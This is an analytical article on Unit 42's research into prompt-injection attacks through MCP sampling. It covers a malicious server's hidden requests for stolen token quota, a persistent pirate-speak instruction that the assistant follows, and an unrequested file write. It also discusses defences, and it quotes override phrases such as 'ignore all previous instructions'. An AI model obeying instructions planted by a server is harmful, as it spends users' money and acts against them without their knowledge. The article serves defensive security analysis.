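# Unit 42's December 2025 research on attacks through Model Context Protocol sampling

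## How MCP sampling works

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Its sampling feature lets an outside program send a prompt to the user's own language model and receive the output. In December 2025 Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported three ways for a malicious program to abuse sampling: spending the user's paid model quota on hidden work, planting instructions that persist through a conversation, and triggering a file write the user never asked for. Unit 42 demonstrated these attacks in a laboratory on one coding assistant, which it chose not to name, and there were no real victims. The report was out by December 6, the date on OffSeq's *New Prompt Injection Attack Vectors Through MCP Sampling*, an entry in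 a public threat database.

### An ordinary tool call

An MCP system consists of a host, a client and a server. The host is the application the user works in, such as a code editor with an AI assistant. The client is the part of the host that manages the connection to a server. The server is a separate program, often written by a different author, that provides the host with data, prompt templates and, most often, tools, which are functions the model can call. One host can connect to several servers at once.

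Suppose a developer has installed a server with a tool named summarize_file, an example Unit 42 uses to explain the feature. When the editor starts, its client connects to the server, requests a list of what it offers, and registers the tool, so the model has the tool's name and description from then on. When the developer asks for a summary of a file, the model selects summarize_file and outputs a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the file's location. The client shows the developer a permission prompt. If the developer consents, the client sends the call to the server in JSON-RPC, a common message format that programs use to run functions in other programs. The server runs the tool and returns the result. The client adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model has available when it generates a reply, and the model writes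 an answer for the developer.

Throughout this exchange, the client controls when the model runs and what goes into it, and the server only answers calls. The server also has to produce the summary itself, which it does in Unit 42's example with its own summarization algorithm. The server's developer could instead have it call a model through an account with a model provider, but then somebody has to pay for the account, and one more company receives the contents of the file.

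### Turning the request around

With sampling, the server reads the file, then sends the client the file's text with an instruction to summarize it in three key points. The user's own model writes the summary, and the client returns it to the server. The name comes from machine learning, where a model generates text by repeatedly sampling the next token from a range of likely candidates. A token is a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word, and providers meter and bill model use in tokens.

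The original November 2024 version of *Sampling*, the Model Context Protocol specification page that defines the feature, already explains its purpose. Sampling lets servers use a language model without an API key, the credential that ties model use to a paying account, while clients keep control over which model runs. A server can rate the importance of low cost, speed and capability, each from 0 to 1, and can suggest models by name. The client makes the final choice. For example, a client without access to Anthropic's Claude models might substitute one of Google's Gemini models.

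Control over cost is weaker than control over model choice. The user's account pays for every sampling request, but unless the client imposes limits, the server controls how often requests are sent and how long the answers may be. The specification also recommends that clients respect a server's model hints. A malicious server could use these hints to request the most capable model, which is usually the most expensive, and a client that followed the recommendation would tend to use it.

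The November 2025 version of Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, the one in force when Unit 42 published, lays out the sequence as follows, here with the summarizing server filled in:

1. While it is running summarize_file, the server sends the client a message of the type sampling/createMessage. This is the sampling request.
2. The client shows the request to the user, who can approve it, edit it or refuse it. After a refusal the client returns an error to the server.
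3. The client passes the approved request to the model.
4. The model generates the summary and returns it to the client.
5. The client shows the summary to the user, who can again approve or change it.
6. The client sends the approved summary to the server.

The server can then return the summary as the result of the original tool call. A single request from the developer therefore runs the model at least three times, first to pick the tool, then to write the summary for the server, and finally to write the answer. The run that writes the summary is separate from the developer's conversation, and its output enters that conversation only through the tool result.

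In July 2026, the protocol changed how servers send sampling requests. The server now puts its request inside its reply to the tool call, and the client repeats the call with the model's output attached, according to Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026). Both user reviews still happen at the same points in the sequence. *Sampling* also marks the feature as deprecated, which means it is still in the specification but not for use in new software.

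### What the server puts in the request

Four fields of the sampling request bear on security, and the server fills in all of them.

The first, *messages*, holds the prompt as a list of messages, each with the role "user" or "assistant". A server can label its own text "user", which is the normal way to use the feature. In the specification's own example, a server's question about the capital of France has the "user" label although no user typed it. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026), a security analysis of the specification, counts this as a design weakness because the model receives the server's text in the same format as a real person's. It also finds nothing in the specification that requires a host to show the difference on screen. Since the list stands for the whole conversation so far, a server could also write "assistant" messages, supplying the model with earlier replies it never gave.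 The client can alter the messages before they reach the model, and the review in step 2 is partly there to let the user do the same. The July 2026 text adds that the list should not carry over from one sampling request to the next.

The optional *systemPrompt* field gives the model general guidance on how to behave for this request, such as acting as a security-focused code reviewer. Models usually give a system prompt more weight than other text, which makes the field attractive to an attacker. The client may change or drop the system prompt without telling the server. The 2026 version of the sampling page includes this permission, while the November 2025 version shows the field in an example but has no rule about it.

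The server can use *includeContext* to ask for context beyond its own text. The default, "none", adds nothing. "thisServer" asks the client to include context from the requesting server, and "allServers" asks for context from every server connected to the host. If the developer's editor is also connected to an email server, "allServers" could add text from the mailbox to a prompt that the summarizing server wrote, and that server would then receive the answer. The 2026 text also lets the client silently modify or ignore this field, and gives protecting sensitive information as one possible reason.

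The last field, *maxTokens*, is required and sets the maximum length of the model's output. Under the 2026 text, the client must respect this limit, but it protects the user less than it seems to, because the server sets the limit and the user pays for the tokens. A client can stop the model earlier and still comply. The limit doesn't apply to the length of the server's prompt or the number of requests.

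### The approval step

The user's two reviews are the main protection against a malicious server, but the specification only recommends them. In wording unchanged since November 2024, a person SHOULD always be "in the loop" and able to refuse a sampling request. Hosts SHOULD also make requests easy to review, let users see and edit the prompt before it goes to the model, and show them the generated answer before it goes to the server. Host developers can choose how to do this because "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

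By convention in internet standards, MUST in capital letters marks an absolute requirement, and software that breaks it does not conform to the standard. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. A host that sends every sampling request straight to the model without an approval step therefore goes against strong advice but can still conform to MCP.

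Most of the mandatory sampling rules in the November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification concern message formats. For example, a client MUST declare that it supports sampling, and a message that carries a tool's result MUST contain nothing else. The sampling page also lists five general security points. Four are recommendations: user approval controls, checks on message content, respect for model hints, and rate limiting (capping how often a server may send requests). The fifth is mandatory and requires both sides to handle sensitive data "appropriately", without defining the word.

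The softer wording has some merit. Nobody is there to approve requests during an overnight job, and a tool that processes a long file in twenty pieces would show its user forty approval prompts, which the user would soon stop reading. Even a host that follows every recommendation depends on the user's attention. In the running example, the request contains the full text of the file, and the user could easily miss one extra sentence at the end of several hundred lines.

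### Tools inside a sampling request

The MCP revision of November 25, 2025, released about two weeks before Unit 42's report appeared, allowed servers to include formal tool definitions in sampling requests, along with a setting that leaves tool use to the model, requires it or forbids it. *Sampling With Tools* (Chafik, 2025) had proposed the change that September as SEP-1577. Previously, a server that wanted the model to use tools had to describe them in its prompt and extract the model's intended calls from ordinary prose. Servers may send sampling requests with tools only to clients that have declared support for them.

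The summarizing server's extra tool might look up abbreviations in a company glossary. The model then answers the first sampling request with a call to the glossary tool instead of a summary. The client shows that call to the user and, after approval, passes it to the server. The server runs the lookup and sends a second sampling request, which contains the whole exchange so far plus the glossary entry. The loop continues until the model returns a finished summary. Every round uses more of the user's tokens, and the specification again recommends but does not require a cap on the number of rounds.

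The server runs these tools itself, so the revision alone does not give it access to other servers' tools. Chafik considered allowing that access but left it out of the proposal. He warned that a user who approved a Gmail tool by mistake would give the requesting server access to private email through sampling. He also noted that a client could allow such access in its own implementation of sampling, without any change to the protocol, so whether a server can reach other servers' tools depends partly on each host's developers.

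The same revision discouraged the two wider values of *includeContext*, "thisServer" and "allServers". Servers SHOULD now avoid both, and SHOULD NOT send them to a client that has not declared support for them. Chafik's stated reason was that the specification had defined the values ambiguously, which made sampling hard to implement in full. He thought this might have contributed to how few clients supported sampling. The change also narrows a route by which one server's data could reach another.

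### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows an attacker's instructions. In a simple example from *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), a study of attacks on MCP, a prompt contains a request to summarize an article, followed by an order to ignore all previous instructions and reveal the system prompt. The model may treat the order as a legitimate part of its task.

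The weakness is that a language model receives its entire input as one sequence of tokens, including the system prompt, the user's question, file contents and tool results. Markers show where each part begins, and training makes the model more likely to obey some parts than others, but this learned tendency can fail. Programs that use databases can avoid a similar problem by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Language models have no equivalent separation. Instructions and data are both ordinary language, and a model that summarizes a document has to process every sentence in it, including any phrased as orders.

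Attackers often exploit this indirectly. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and waits for a model to read it during a routine task. The file in the running example could also contain such instructions, and even a benign server would pass them on.

A malicious server with access to sampling can write instructions directly into the prompt, so it does not need to hide them in a file. In an ordinary tool call, the server's text reaches the model as a tool result, which the host can mark as outside material. In a sampling request, the server can combine the file's contents, the expected instruction to summarize them and an extra instruction of its own, all labeled "user". Unit 42 points out that the server also controls what happens to the model's response, so it can remove any trace of the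 extra instruction before returning the summary. The model cannot reliably tell that the extra instruction did not come from the user. Detection therefore depends on any filter the client applies and on the user, if the host shows them the request.

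## The three attacks Unit 42 demonstrated

### Threat model and setup

In its threat model, Unit 42 assumed that the host, the client and the language model worked correctly and that only the server was hostile. The server might be malicious when the user installed it, or an attacker might take it over later, for example by inserting malicious code into a software package it depends on. Unit 42 excluded programming flaws in MCP software, attacks on the client's infrastructure, and tricking a user into installing the server.

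All three attacks depend on that installation, which is a plausible assumption. *Breaking the Protocol* surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% told readers to run code straight from a GitHub address without checking its integrity. The assumption still limits how much the demonstrations prove, because a malicious program already running on someone's computer can do a lot of harm without a language model.

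Unit 42 built its server from Anthropic's "everything" server, which exercises every feature of MCP. According to Glama's *Everything MCP Server*, a copy of the server's documentation in an online directory, it is a test server for people who build clients. One of its built-in tools sends a prompt to the user's model through sampling and returns the reply, with a default limit of 100 tokens. Unit 42 added a tool named code_summarizer, which takes a piece of code and sends it to the model through sampling with a fixed request for a summary. The tool works, and nothing obvious would stop the model from using it. The researchers had it summarize the main source file of the "everything" server itself.

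The host was a code editor with a widely used AI assistant. Unit 42 said it withheld the product's name to stay impartial and because other assistants that support sampling could carry the same risk. It did not name the model either.

In each demonstration, the server added an instruction to the summary request. Unit 42 sometimes describes this as adding text to the user's prompt, which is a little misleading because the server changes only its own sampling prompt, not what the developer types into the editor. The model handles the sampling prompt in a separate exchange that the developer may never see.

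### A story at the user's expense

In the first demonstration, the extra instruction was to write a fictional story along with the summary. The model wrote both in one reply, which the client returned to the server. The developer saw only a normal summary of the file, with headings for its purpose, main components and uses. The server's log also contained the story, which was about a character called the Code Whisperer. The extra output, which Unit 42 put at about 1,000 words, was charged to the user's account.

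A story that long would not fit in the 100 tokens that the stock sampling tool requests by default, so Unit 42's tool presumably requested a much higher limit. It could do this because the server sets that field.

The developer didn't see the story because this host showed a brief summary instead of the tool's full output, and the summary left the story out. The developer could have found it only by expanding the raw server output, which few people have any reason to do. Unit 42 cautions that other hosts might show the full reply or warn about hidden content.

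That caution applies to the server Unit 42 built, which seems to have left the story in its tool result and relied on the host to remove it. A more careful attacker could have the server cut the story out of the reply before returning the summary. The developer would then see nothing odd, even on a host that displays tool results in full. The story would still be visible if the host showed sampling replies for approval or logged them, so those two features matter more than how a host displays tool results.

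The server could also have requested the story in a separate sampling request. Combining it with the summary request helps the attacker on a host that asks for consent each time, because the user sees one approval prompt instead of two, and most of that prompt is the expected request to summarize code.

### What the hidden words cost

At three quarters of a word per token, 1,000 words is about 1,333 tokens. Token prices vary by model, so for illustration the dollar figures here assume $15 per million output tokens. At that price, the story costs the user about two cents.

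| Hidden stories | Extra output tokens | Cost at the assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,333 | $0.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 million | $20 |
| 12,500 (one developer, 50 a day for 250 working days) | 16.7 million | $250 |
| 50,000 (1,000 developers, 50 each in one day) | 66.7 million | $1,000 |

A single developer would probably not notice one day's loss, which is a dollar in this example. But the attacker collects from every installation, so with a thousand users the server would obtain about 67 million tokens of free model output a day. Developers on a flat monthly subscription might pay nothing extra but would reach their usage limit sooner.

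The estimate excludes input tokens, which providers also charge for, usually at a lower rate. If the server leaves the story in its tool result, the main assistant has to read it as input. The estimate is also based on a fixed story length, but a server could ask for much more text. A reply of 16,384 tokens would cost about 25 cents at the same assumed price, and the server could send several such requests during one tool call unless the client capped them.

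### Whether the theft needed sampling

When Microsoft's code editor VS Code added sampling in June 2025, *The Complete MCP Experience* (Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt, 2025) described servers' ability to use the user's existing model subscription as a benefit. Unit 42's first attack misuses that ability. The story it produces is worthless to an attacker, but it stands in for work that somebody would otherwise have to pay for, such as writing spam or translating documents.

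A malicious server can run up a user's bill without sampling. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Max Tokens* by changing only the text that the model reads about an ordinary MCP tool. Their altered tool takes two extra inputs, a step number and a long comma-separated list. Each time the model calls the tool and writes out the list, the server replies that the job is progressing and the next step is due, so the model calls again with another list. If the model shortens the list, the server asks for a complete one. The server returns the real result only after the last step, so the user still gets a correct answer.

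Zhou and colleagues tested the method on six models in a simulated agent. On one set of tasks, Mistral Large's average output rose from 87 tokens per query to 57,255, or 658 times as many. On another set, Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 260 tokens to 81,830, and the model still completed 96.2% of the tasks, compared with 98.1% with the non-malicious tool. At the price assumed above, 81,830 tokens cost about $1.23, roughly sixty times as much as the story in Unit 42's first demonstration, which wastes fairly little money by comparison.

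The difference is what the attacker gets for the tokens. The lists in *Beyond Max Tokens* are padding. A server could perhaps ask for something useful instead, since the model sends its inputs to the server, but it would have to steer the main assistant into unrelated work in the middle of the developer's conversation. With sampling, the server can directly run prompts of its own choosing on the user's account and keep the results. This is the only power in the three demonstrations that sampling plainly adds.

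### Instructions that outlast the tool call

The second demonstration begins with the same request for a code summary. This time the extra instruction told the model to include a particular piece of text in its reply, and that text was itself an instruction about how to answer from then on. The instruction then traveled in four steps:

1. The server sent the summary request with the extra instruction through sampling.
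2. The model returned a summary that contained the planted text.
3. The reply entered the main conversation as part of the tool's output.
4. The main assistant read the planted text as part of its context and followed it in a later answer.

Unit 42 chose a harmless, conspicuous instruction to talk like a pirate. When the developer next asked how to improve the code, the assistant gave eight suggestions in pirate speak, on topics such as naming, error handling and testing. The developer had told the assistant not to use any tools for this question, so the planted text in the conversation changed the answer without the malicious server taking part in producing it.

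This is more worrying than the stolen tokens, since a real attacker would pick an instruction that nobody notices, such as one to recommend a particular software package or leave a certain kind of flaw out of code reviews. Unit 42 did not test such instructions, and pirate speak is weak evidence that they would work. Models are used to requests for a change of style, which conflict with nothing the developer wants, but their safety training might make them more likely to refuse an instruction to hide security flaws.

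Unit 42 also doesn't establish how long the effect lasts. It describes a lasting compromise of the entire session but shows only one later exchange. Given the mechanism, the instruction would probably keep working as long as the planted text stays in the context. That text might disappear when the developer opens a new conversation or when the host shortens a long one to make room.

The server could have planted the pirate instruction without sampling, because it writes the tool result itself. Putting the instruction there directly would have skipped the first two steps and used the weakness in tool results that *MCPGuard* (2025) describes. The server can also plant instructions before any tool call by putting them in its tool descriptions, as the security firm Trail of Bits explained in *Jumping the line* (2025).

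Sampling might still make the attack somewhat easier. The model could adapt the planted text to the conversation or work it into the summary, and a filter that looks for known phrases might then miss it. *Breaking the Protocol* recorded a higher success rate for injection through sampling than through altered tool responses, 67.2% against 52.1%, but these were different sets of attacks, so the gap does not isolate the effect of sampling. Unit 42 could have tested that effect quite easily by placing the same pirate instruction directly in the tool result and comparing the outcomes, but it reports no such test.

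### A file the user never asked for

In the third demonstration, the extra instruction triggered a second tool, writeFile, which saves text to a file on the user's computer. The developer received the summary they had asked for, but the tool also saved the model's response to a file in a local folder. The assistant mentioned this in the middle of the summary, where a reader could easily miss it.

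Unit 42 identifies the file inconsistently. It calls the file tmp.txt in the text, but one screenshot shows a command to write everything_summary.log, and the caption of another refers to a .tmp file. The screenshots may come from separate runs. The inconsistency makes the sequence of events harder to reconstruct, but it does not cast doubt on whether a file was written.

It is also unclear which model run called writeFile. It could have been the main assistant, which talks to the developer, or the nested run, which answers the server's sampling request. The two may use different models. Unit 42 says the hidden instruction in the sampling prompt caused the model to write the summary and invoke the tool, which suggests it was the nested run. But its captions say the copilot invoked the tool, which sounds more like the main assistant.

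If it was the nested run, the host must have allowed tool use during sampling. It may have interpreted a tool call that the model wrote as text, or supplied tools itself, as Chafik suggested it might. If the editor already followed the November 2025 revision, the server could have defined writeFile in its request and run it itself. The model's call would then only have triggered something that the malicious server's author wanted done anyway.

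If the main assistant made the tool call, the attack works like the pirate example. The nested model's reply carries an instruction back into the conversation, and the main assistant follows it. This explanation requires no unusual behavior from the host, but the file write should then have gone through the host's usual permission check for tools. Unit 42's description of a normal MCP exchange includes a prompt that asks the user for permission before a tool runs. Perhaps the host skipped the prompt, the researchers had given standing permission, or somebody clicked to approve. Unit 42's conclusion that the action took place without explicit consent depends on which of these happened.

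On either account, the malicious server supplied the writeFile tool, so the attacker's code wrote the file, which makes the demonstration much less alarming than it first appears. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) warns that a server on the user's machine runs with the same privileges as the client unless the host restricts it. A malicious server with those privileges can run any command the client could, and the user can't see what it runs. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) likewise describes servers that run harmful code in their own environment without involving the model. If Unit 42's server could write a file when the model called the tool, it could have written the same file as soon as it started, without sampling or any tool call.

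The attack would matter more if the malicious server could not access the disk itself, because it ran on a remote computer or because the host confined it. The server would then have to get the assistant to use a file tool from another, trusted server. Unit 42 says this is possible and names the commonly used filesystem server as an example, but does not report trying it. Sampling would not be essential there either, since an instruction in an ordinary tool result might lead the assistant to make the same call.

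### What Unit 42 left out

Unit 42's biggest omission is whether the editor showed the developer the instruction to write a story, or the story itself, for approval. The specification recommends both reviews, and the developer could have refused at either one. The attacks may have succeeded because the host had no approval step, because the developer consented once at the start, or because the researchers approved everything to see what would happen next, and each explanation would call for a different remedy.

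A user could realistically approve sampling once and not be asked again. In Copilot, the AI assistant in VS Code, users currently approve sampling server by server, according to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, and server developers should not assume that every tool call produces a prompt. VS Code is phasing out an older way of running the assistant that includes a command to open a log of sampling requests, where a story like Unit 42's should appear. Nothing identifies VS Code as the product Unit 42 tested, and its approval rules may have been different in 2025.

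Unit 42 also does not report the number of trials or the success rate. A single success shows that an attack can work on a particular host. That may be enough evidence for the token theft, because language models normally write stories on request. The other two attacks depend on the model treating planted text as an instruction, which it may do nearly every time or only occasionally. Because Unit 42 names neither the model nor the product, outside researchers cannot repeat the tests under the same conditions, and the product's users cannot find out whether they were exposed or whether the vendor has since changed anything.

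Unit 42 lists data theft as a possible impact of the first and third attacks, and its summary also lists it under the second, but none of the demonstrations stole any data. The server did receive the source file, because the developer had asked it to summarize that file, but any malicious summarizing tool could keep a copy, with or without sampling. To get more data, the server would need the sampling request to include other material, such as earlier parts of the conversation or documents from another server. That depends on whether the host honors requests for wider context, which Unit 42 does not report testing.

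## Defences and the response of vendors and MCP's maintainers

After the three demonstrations, Unit 42 recommends controls to the developers of MCP hosts. It says it evaluates these controls but reports no tests of them. It gives no figures for how many malicious prompts a scanner would catch or how many harmless ones it would block, and it does not describe rerunning the attacks with any control switched on. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells security products for AI systems and advertises them before and after the recommendations. The missing tests are a bigger problem than this commercial interest, because the controls are generic and developers could build them without buying anything.

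### Scanning prompts and replies

Unit 42 recommends that hosts scan each sampling request for signs of prompt injection. Its examples include the label "System:", openings such as "You are now", and text hidden in invisible characters or in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like a random string. Such a scan takes little compute and would catch careless attackers, but the demonstrations don't depend on any of these signs. A sampling prompt already consists of instructions, and the server only has to add one more in ordinary English. A filter that blocked requests for a "story" would miss requests for a "tale" and would also block requests from a legitimate server that helps novelists.

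Unit 42 also recommends scanning the model's replies for phrases such as "For all future requests" and removing text that reads like an instruction. This defence targets the pirate instruction in the second demonstration. An attacker could again get past a simple filter by rewording the instruction. A strict filter would damage legitimate replies, such as a summary of a chatbot's source code, which may have to quote the chatbot's instructions.

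Even a perfect filter on sampling replies would not stop the second attack, because the server could add the pirate instruction to the tool result afterwards. The host would have to check tool results as well, including those from servers that never use sampling.

Scanning is more likely to work against the third attack. Unit 42 recommends watching for unexpected tool calls, which the host can find without interpreting prose because each call is structured text that includes the tool's name. Summarizing code doesn't require writing a file, so the host could block a file-writing call if it knew the task was only a summary.

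### Templates, limits and isolation

Unit 42 proposes strict templates that keep the user's content separate from the server's additions. It doesn't explain how they would work in sampling, where the server writes the whole prompt and has already pasted in the user's file. In one possible design, the client would store the wording of common tasks, and the server would select a task such as "summarize" and supply only the text. The server could then put its request for a story only inside that text, which the client would mark as material to read. The model might still follow the request. Sampling would also be much less useful to server developers, because they could run only the tasks that the client's developers had thought of.

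Token limits address the first attack more directly. The server sets *maxTokens*, so the client needs its own ceiling, and Unit 42 suggests basing it on the type of task. Suppose an ordinary summary takes 300 tokens and the client stops every summary at 500. That leaves room for about 200 hidden tokens instead of the story's 1,333. For a thousand developers who each make 50 calls a day, the number of hidden tokens would fall from about 67 million a day to 10 million. However, the client has to infer the type of task from a prompt the server wrote, so a malicious server could get a higher limit by presenting its request as a long technical report.

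A rate limit alone would not have caught the story, because it came through a request that the developer's own question had triggered. The limit becomes useful when combined with a cap on tokens per reply. A server restricted to 20 requests an hour and 500 tokens per reply can use at most 10,000 output tokens an hour, which cost 15 cents at the $15 per million assumed earlier. The client should also count the tokens in the server's prompts, because *maxTokens* doesn't cover them.

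Unit 42 also suggests flagging unusual token use. That might expose a legitimate server that an attacker has taken over, since its token use would suddenly rise. A server that was malicious from the start would have no earlier period of legitimate use for comparison.

Isolating servers from the conversation history would not have stopped any of the three attacks. Isolation is a sensible protection against data theft because it keeps a server from reading earlier messages, but these attacks worked by getting text into the model and did not require access to the history.

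The last control, explicit approval for every tool call, would let the developer refuse writeFile, but it can't stop a malicious server from writing a file with its own code. To prevent that, the host has to confine the server. On macOS and Linux, but not Windows, VS Code offers a sandbox that restricts a local server to the folders and web domains the user permits. However, VS Code automatically approves a sandboxed server's tool calls, so Unit 42's server could still write an unrequested file in a permitted folder without prompting the developer. The sandbox would probably not affect the first two attacks, because the client makes the model request on the server's behalf.

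### Approval steps in Microsoft's and GitHub's products

Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub document an approval step for sampling in four products, three of which had one before Unit 42 published its research. In June 2025, VS Code's *May 2025 (version 1.101)* (2025) introduced sampling as an experimental feature. Users had to confirm only a server's first sampling request. They could also open a log of each server's requests and choose which models it could use.

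Visual Studio, Microsoft's older and separate development environment, followed in September. Microsoft's *Getting the most out of MCP in Visual Studio* (2025) describes a dialog that shows all details of the request before the model runs. Later that month, Microsoft's *Unlocking MCP in JetBrains* (2025) explained sampling in the Copilot extension for JetBrains editors. The extension asks for confirmation twice, once for the tool call and once for the model call. Users can set the allowed models for all servers or for each one. The walkthrough uses the same "everything" server that Unit 42 modified for its attacks.

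GitHub added sampling to Copilot CLI, the terminal version of its assistant, on March 30, 2026. Its release note, which NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.13* (2026) reproduces, mentions "user approval via a new review prompt". GitHub's *Understanding MCP Servers* adds that the user must approve every request, and that servers therefore cannot "silently consume your AI quota". This slightly overstates the protection, because Unit 42's server added its request for a story to a request for a summary, which the developer had good reason to approve. A Copilot CLI user could approve the summary without realizing that they were also using quota on a story.

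It is also unclear how often Copilot now asks for approval. VS Code's documentation currently describes approval per server, although VS Code runs Copilot on the same underlying software as Copilot CLI. GitHub's page may be out of date, or the two products may apply different rules. Approval per server is much weaker, because a malicious server can get consent with a harmless first request and add hidden instructions from the second onward.

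Some modes are meant to run unattended. In VS Code's Autopilot mode, a server can use sampling only if the user has already approved it. GitHub's *Command-line commands* lists an option that lets Copilot CLI run all tools without confirmation. This option is required when another program operates the CLI. The broadest option, which GitHub calls "yolo", grants all permissions for tools, file paths and web addresses. Sampling isn't listed among those permissions, so its prompt may still appear.

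Users also have less control than before over which models servers can use. Restricting an unfamiliar server to a cheap model doesn't prevent token theft, but it lowers the cost. VS Code's setting for this affects sampling only in the older way of running the assistant, which is planned for removal in February 2027.

### Whether a user would notice

A developer who read the whole of Visual Studio's dialog would probably have caught Unit 42's first two attacks, because a request for fiction or pirate speak looks out of place in a prompt about code. A real attacker would choose a less conspicuous instruction, such as one to recommend a certain software package or to save the summary with writeFile, which could pass for a feature of the server. Legitimate sampling prompts are also full of instructions from the server's author, and the user has no clean copy of the prompt for comparison.

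The dialog may not show the instruction, because invisible characters stay invisible in an approval prompt. The client has to remove or reveal them first, and Unit 42's scanning would help with this. Repeated prompts are also a problem, because a JetBrains user who has just approved the tool call may well approve the model call seconds later without reading it.

The model's reply would be easier for users to judge than the request, because a thousand-word story is harder to overlook than the sentence that asked for it. The specification recommends showing the reply to the user before the server receives it. But in GitHub's description of Copilot CLI, the user approves the request, and Copilot then generates the response and returns it to the server without a second review. Microsoft's posts on Visual Studio and JetBrains likewise describe only checks before the model runs. Hosts could add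 this second review without any change to the protocol.

### Reactions to the research

Anthropic, Microsoft and GitHub do not appear to have responded publicly to Unit 42's findings. Unit 42 named no vendor, so none of them had a specific accusation to answer. Unit 42 says it shared the findings with fellow members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange information about threats. Unit 42 does not mention notifying the maker of the coding assistant.

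Anthropic did respond to a different MCP problem. The security company OX Security had found that operating-system commands passed through an MCP interface would run even when the MCP server failed to start. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic did not accept this as a valid vulnerability because it required explicit user permission. Anthropic might apply the same reasoning to sampling and hold the host and the user responsible for an attack the user had approved, but this is a guess.

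Security-minded developers took the research seriously. In February, the security firm Blueinfy argued in *Model Context Protocol Sampling Attack* (2026) that sampling lets a server write prompts rather than only act as a passive tool. In April, Dumbris wrote in *MCP Server-Initiated Sampling* (2026) that sampling is one of the most dangerous features in the specification. Dumbris credited Unit 42 with four attack vectors, although Unit 42 had described three.

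Other developers mainly wanted sampling to be more widely available. Flores, in *Copilot CLI Weekly*, welcomed the Copilot CLI release because server developers would no longer need their own model subscriptions. Flores described the review prompt as the user's means of control and did not mention Unit 42. In *MCP Sampling Support*, a user on the forum of the code editor Cursor requested the feature because VS Code already had it.

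### MCP deprecates sampling

On April 14, 2026, about two weeks after Copilot CLI added sampling, Van Gent (2026) proposed phasing out the feature in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*. The proposal, SEP-2577, also covered two lesser features. Roots lets a client tell servers which folders to work in, and Logging lets servers send log messages to the client. At a meeting, core contributors to MCP had identified these three features as having the weakest adoption relative to their complexity.

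For sampling, Van Gent gave three reasons:

- Client developers have to build human approval, model selection, security measures and, since November 2025, support for repeated tool use.
- Few clients had added sampling since its release in November 2024.
- Servers that need a language model can call a provider directly.

Security appears in the first reason only as part of the work of building a client. In a separate passage on security, sampling is described as the most security-sensitive of the three features because attackers can use it for prompt injection and data theft. Van Gent does not mention Unit 42, and there is no good evidence that its research led to the proposal. The contributors may have known about the research, but complexity and low adoption would have been enough reason for the proposal.

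Van Gent considered turning sampling into an optional extension, but thought that adapting existing software would be complicated and error-prone. Removing sampling immediately would have disrupted people still using it. The maintainers accepted the proposal to deprecate it, and the change appears in the specification of July 28, 2026. Sampling will stay in the specification for at least twelve months after that, so the maintainers can remove it in July 2027 at the earliest. Software that still supports an older version of the protocol can continue to use sampling after its removal.

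The same specification also moved sampling requests into the server's replies, through a separate proposal. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists this as a replacement for requests that the server starts on its own. The change prevents one kind of abuse, in which a server starts using the model while the developer is away and the client is sending it nothing. The client can also trace every sampling request to a particular call and limit how many each call may produce. If the user refuses a request, the client can drop the exchange, because the server is not waiting for an answer.

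The change would probably not have stopped Unit 42's attacks, which all began with a call to the summarizing tool. The server could put the same prompt, with the same extra instruction, into its reply to that call. Support for older servers also weakens the protection. mcp-use, a toolkit for building MCP software, treats sampling as deprecated but can still handle direct requests from servers that use the earlier protocol. A malicious server could presumably claim to use that protocol.

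### Servers that call a model themselves

MCP's maintainers advise developers whose servers currently use sampling to switch to calling model providers directly. If the server's developer pays the provider, the first attack becomes pointless, because the attacker would have to pay for generating the story. The user would still be exposed to the padded tool calls that Zhou and colleagues demonstrated.

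Many developers of free servers can't afford to pay for every user's summaries, and some will probably ask users for an API key instead. MCP hosts already make it easy to give a server such keys, and GitHub explains how to pass them in the server's configuration. A malicious server with the user's key would be worse than one with sampling. It could spend the user's money at any time and send the key to somebody else, and the host couldn't show an approval prompt or enforce a token limit. The user's only protection would be a spending limit set with the provider.

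Direct calls do little to prevent the other two attacks, because the server still writes the tool result and can plant instructions in it, such as one that leads the main assistant to call writeFile.

The user's data may also go to a provider that neither the user nor their employer chose, possibly under weaker terms on storage and training. The host can't show the user the prompt or the reply, because neither passes through the host. Sampling with a careful approval step could be more private when an honest server handles confidential code.

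## How the risk compares with other MCP security problems

### Products that support sampling

A malicious server can abuse sampling only if the user's host supports it, and most hosts do not. On May 25, 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, the official list of compatible products, had 113 entries. All were listed as supporting tools, but only 17 (15%) were listed as fully or partially supporting sampling. Those 17 included VS Code with GitHub Copilot and the coding agents Amp and goose, but not Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, ChatGPT or Google's Gemini CLI.

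The 15% figure is a share of products. The share of programmers with access to sampling may be well above that, because VS Code is so widely used. The share of all AI application users with access may be lower, because ChatGPT and Anthropic's apps don't offer the feature. The list is also incomplete. Its community contributors have added no entries for Visual Studio, Copilot CLI or the Copilot extension for JetBrains editors, although Microsoft and GitHub document sampling in all three.

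### Success rates in the laboratory

Unit 42 gave no success rates, but *Breaking the Protocol*, a January 2026 paper by Narek Maloyan and Dmitry Namiot, reports them. Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios with five servers and three models. They adapted 710 from two existing test collections and wrote the other 137 to test features specific to MCP. Where possible, they also ran the attacks without MCP by letting the model call the same functions directly.

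| Route of attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a resource (read-only data that a server provides, such as a file) | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| One server's output misdirecting another server's tools | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Sampling request | Not applicable | 67.2% |

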